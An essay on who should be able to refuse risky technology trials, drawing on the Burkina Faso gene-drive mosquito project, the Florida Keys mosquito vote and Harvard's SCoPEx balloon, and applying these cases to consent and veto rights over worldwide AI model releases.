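Even a long consultation doesn't guarantee that a project can go ahead. The research consortium Target Malaria, funded mainly by the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, hopes to fight malaria with a gene drive. An animal normally passes a given gene variant to about half its offspring. With a gene drive, nearly all of them inherit it, so the variant can spread through a whole mosquito population. A variant that made females sterile could make the population collapse.

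The consortium began work in Burkina Faso in 2012 and planned to start with mosquitoes that had no gene drive. In 2019, with the agreement of the village of Bana, it released about 6,400 modified sterile males, the first such release in Africa. Yao's *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* reports that the team then collected mosquitoes every month for seven months and found none with the modification.

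The second strain produced mostly male offspring. According to Target Malaria (2025), the national biosafety agency approved its release on 11 July 2025 and the environmental agency followed on 15 July. An ethics committee and the communities at the field sites also agreed. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan.

A week later, police raided the institute that ran the project and the authorities suspended its work. On 22 August the research ministry ended the project. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, describes police searching everyone in case researchers had mosquitoes in their pockets. The government also sent a team to spray the village with insecticide.

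Local critics had opposed the project for years. On the day of the release, a coalition of Burkinabè groups asked the government to suspend the permit and publish the documents behind it. Coalition member Ali Tapsoba told APA (2025) that the mosquito eggs came from London and Italy and that the country should pursue safer alternatives. The coalition warned that a gene drive's effects on health and ecosystems were unknown and might be irreversible. The mosquitoes in Souroukoudingan had no gene drive, but the critics were objecting to the programme's direction. Moloo (2018) had already argued that, for a technology with such wide effects, the consent of "only a handful of local residents" wasn't enough.

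Disinformation about the mosquitoes also spread. AIRA (2024), a health-information alliance hosted by the World Health Organization (WHO), reported in March that figures linked to Russian groups were calling them part of a Western plot to make money from the malaria vaccine. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) mentions disinformation on social media sites linked to the government.

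Burkina Faso's military government is led by Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who seized power in September 2022 and emphasises national independence. In June and July 2025, the government revoked the licences of 21 international or internationally funded organisations.

It isn't clear which of these decided the matter. T-invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) blames Russia, but it also quotes an American security analyst who says that outsiders don't know exactly how Traoré's government makes decisions. It also cites a French report that a Russian-backed news agency's main channels had limited reach. According to a database summary of Kupferschmidt's article, the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research. Officials could have been sincere even if false stories had caused some of the opposition. Hostility to foreign money seems unlikely to be the whole explanation,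 because two state agencies approved the release in the same weeks that the government was revoking licences.

### The Florida Keys vote

Florida residents voted on genetically modified mosquitoes before their release there. The British company Oxitec wanted to test males whose offspring would die young, to reduce the numbers of a species that spreads dengue and Zika. It proposed a trial in Key Haven, a neighbourhood of about 1,000 people near Key West.

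Federal regulators cleared the mosquito trial in August 2016. After local protests, the elected board that controls mosquitoes in the Keys put two non-binding questions on the November ballot, one for Key Haven and one for the rest of the county. Roen's *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test* reports that Key Haven voted 419 to 224 against the trial, while the rest of the county voted 23,218 to 16,912 in favour.

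Scientific American reported that most board members had said they would follow the public vote but had not said what they would do if it split. Eleven days later they compromised. KUNC's *Florida Keys Approves Trial Of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes To Fight Zika* reports that they ruled out Key Haven but approved a trial elsewhere in the Keys. They approved the contract by three votes to two, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*.

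The first release did not happen until 2021. Rosen, in *Mosquitoes are a choice*, complains that the technology has spent fifteen years in "regulatory limbo" in the United States. The vote caused little of that delay, since it held up the board's decision for only about three months. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Oxitec attributed the later delay to the project's transfer from one federal agency to another. Oxitec also reapplied with a new version of the mosquito.

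By the time the board voted on the new version of the mosquito in August 2020, 47 residents had caught dengue in an outbreak. Keys Weekly describes an online meeting at which more than 30 people signed up to speak and only five spoke in favour. Many repeated the slogan "I do not consent", and several asked for another referendum. No board member supported one, and the board approved the trial by four to one. Voters had accepted an earlier version of the mosquito in 2016, but residents near the new site had not been given a separate vote, as Key Haven's had.

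### Harvard's balloon

SCoPEx was a Harvard project to study whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Its researchers wanted to launch a balloon from Kiruna, in the Swedish Arctic, in June 2021. The Keutsch Group, the laboratory behind the project, said the flight would test only the balloon's equipment and release no particles. Kiruna's space centre had been launching scientific balloons since 1974.

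The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people, asked Harvard's advisers and the Swedish Space Corporation to cancel planned test flights for geoengineering research. Its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and complained that nobody had consulted the Sámi or Swedish society. The researchers had set up an independent advisory committee and promised not to fly without its approval, but they had chosen the site before asking the people who lived there.

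In March 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard dropped the flight. The committee recommended waiting for a proper public discussion in Sweden that included Indigenous people, and the researchers agreed. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

Better consultation might not have allowed the flight to go ahead. The Saami Council's *Petition* reports that the council saw no acceptable reason for SCoPEx "in Sweden or elsewhere". Like some of the speakers in Alameda, the council objected to the whole line of research, so no change to the equipment could have met that objection.

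### Who could have said no

These cases would have turned out differently under different rules about who may refuse.

| Who may refuse | Target Malaria, 2025 | Florida Keys, 2016 | SCoPEx, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those nearest | The village agreed, so the release goes ahead | Key Haven refused, so the trial moves | The Saami Council refused, so the flight stops |
| A majority | Unknown without a national vote | The trial goes ahead, even in Key Haven | Unknown without a vote in Sweden |
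| A government | Two agencies approved it, then a ministry ended it | Federal regulators approved it, so it goes ahead | Depends on Swedish ministers |
| No one | The release goes ahead | The trial goes ahead in Key Haven | The flight goes ahead |

Letting the people nearest a trial refuse it worked best in Florida. Oxitec's mosquitoes usually fly no more than a few hundred yards, so the board could tell fairly well who would live among them, and Key Haven could refuse without depriving anyone else of the trial. A gene drive could spread far beyond the village that agreed to it, and Think Global Health raises the question of what happens if such mosquitoes cross into countries that never consented. The balloon posed little physical risk to Kiruna, but the technology it was meant to advance could affect the whole world. The Sámi had as much right as anyone to object to that technology, but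 people in hotter countries who might want it had an equal right to a say.

It also matters who speaks for the people nearby. Key Haven held a ballot. The Saami Council spoke for Sámi in several countries, not just for residents of Kiruna. The account of the villages' agreement in Burkina Faso comes from the consortium that wanted that agreement. Think Global Health argues that a developer shouldn't be the sponsor, public advocate and judge of its own mosquitoes.

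Majority rule can override the people who bear most of the risk. Combined, the two Florida votes were about 57% in favour, which would have been enough to place the trial in Key Haven, a neighbourhood that had rejected it by nearly two to one. However, the two questions differed slightly, and some county voters might have hesitated to impose the trial on Key Haven.

A government can weigh a whole country's interests and enforce its decision. But in Burkina Faso, the government used that power to override a village, two agencies and an ethics committee within two weeks. If it had been required to give detailed reasons and face an appeal, outsiders could at least have judged whether it had acted on evidence or rumour.

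When no one has a right to refuse a project, people with other kinds of power may still stop it. The researchers couldn't fly their balloon without the company that was to launch it, though neither the Saami Council nor any law forced them to cancel the flight. People without such power would have to accept whatever the developer decided.

### A model released worldwide

An AI model available everywhere has no single community closest to it, as Key Haven was. The people most affected could be its users, the workers it competes with or the targets of its misuse. They can refuse particular uses more easily than the model itself. A school could decline to use it for marking essays, or patients could keep it out of their consultations, without affecting anyone elsewhere. But a town can't opt out of misuse such as fraudulent phone calls or attacks on its bank.

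A majority vote would need a worldwide electorate, which doesn't exist. Even if everyone could vote, most people might reject a model that does little for them but lets blind people live more independently, or approve one that makes their own lives slightly easier but puts translators out of work.

Governments can already refuse a model, but some have much more power to do so than others. The American export controls on Fable 5 cut off users everywhere. Most other countries can at best keep a model out of their own territory, and even that is nearly impossible once its weights are public.

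Giving every government a veto over worldwide release would probably block almost every technology. If 190 governments each had an independent 2% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.98^190, or about 98%. Letting each government refuse only for its own territory avoids this problem, but doesn't protect that territory from harm that starts abroad.

If nobody else may refuse a deployment, the developer alone decides whether it goes ahead. The developer can act quickly and knows the model best, but it has the most to gain from launching.

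### Organised interests

Any right to refuse also gives well-organised groups a chance to get their way. The petition against the Key Haven trial gathered more than 168,000 signatures, over twice the population of the Florida Keys. WLRN's *Keys Voters Have Their Say On GMO Mosquitoes* (2016) describes a campaign for the trial that put up signs and sent mailers. The ballot limited the influence of both campaigns because only local voters could take part, and 643 of Key Haven's roughly 1,000 residents did.

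Open meetings offer less protection against an unrepresentative turnout. Most speakers at the board's 2020 meeting were hostile, though in 2016, 58% of voters outside Key Haven had supported the earlier trial. Opinion may have changed since then, but the meeting may also have attracted mainly people with firm views, as Britain's debate on GM crops did.

AI would attract much richer campaigners. A company could pay for opposition to a rival's model, or rally its own users against a restriction. A professional body might reasonably defend its members' jobs while their clients, who would each save a little money by using AI, don't take part. A random panel is harder to pack than a meeting. Requiring objectors to disclose their funding would also help, though it wouldn't catch a foreign government using fake accounts.

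Organised opposition isn't necessarily capture. The Sámi would have had little chance of reaching Harvard as separate individuals, and Tapsoba's coalition asked for documents that a government could reasonably publish. Anyone deciding whether to accept a refusal should check both who is behind it and whether the objection is sound.

### Refusing something useful

A refusal can lead to deaths that the technology would have prevented. WHO estimated that malaria killed 16,146 people in Burkina Faso in 2023, about 1,350 a month. Suppose a gene drive had a one-in-five chance of eventually halving those deaths. Each month's delay would then lead to about 135 more deaths on average, and a two-year delay to about 3,200.

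Those odds are only an illustration, and other tools are reducing the number of lives a gene drive could save. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) says reported deaths fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025, as the country distributed mosquito nets and extended vaccination to every health district. Reported deaths are far fewer than WHO's estimate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the fall shows that the country could make progress without modified mosquitoes.

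Opponents can use the same calculation. If a gene drive might do harm as bad as 100,000 deaths, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of that harm by more than 3.2 percentage points. The delay would only do that if someone used it to learn about the danger or find a safer method. When Burkina Faso halted its research, it destroyed the mosquitoes that researchers were studying. *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reports that the halt also disrupted scientists' plans in Uganda.

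People rarely see the harm done by refusing a technology. If a country refuses modified mosquitoes in 2025, a child who dies of malaria in 2035 won't be known as a victim of that decision, whereas an illness caused by the mosquitoes would make headlines. Similarly, if a government refused an AI model that would have caught some cancers earlier, patients wouldn't know what they had missed. Organisers of a consultation should therefore invite people who might need the technology as well as those who fear it.

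A time limit on refusals would reduce the damage from a mistaken one. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year but can't block them for good. A panel with a similar power could delay an AI model for two months, and the developer would have to answer its objections before launching. If the panel was wrong, the public would lose two months of benefit.

When a release can't be undone, as with a gene drive or a dangerous model's weights, a delay isn't enough. There is a stronger case for letting someone refuse the release outright, after smaller, reversible trials have provided some evidence. The Saami Council and Tapsoba's coalition would probably reply that each successful trial makes the next harder to stop, because by then people have invested money and careers in it. Collingridge had the same worry. The organisers could partly address it by agreeing before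 the first trial who may refuse the last one, and by excluding anyone who has invested in the result from that decision.
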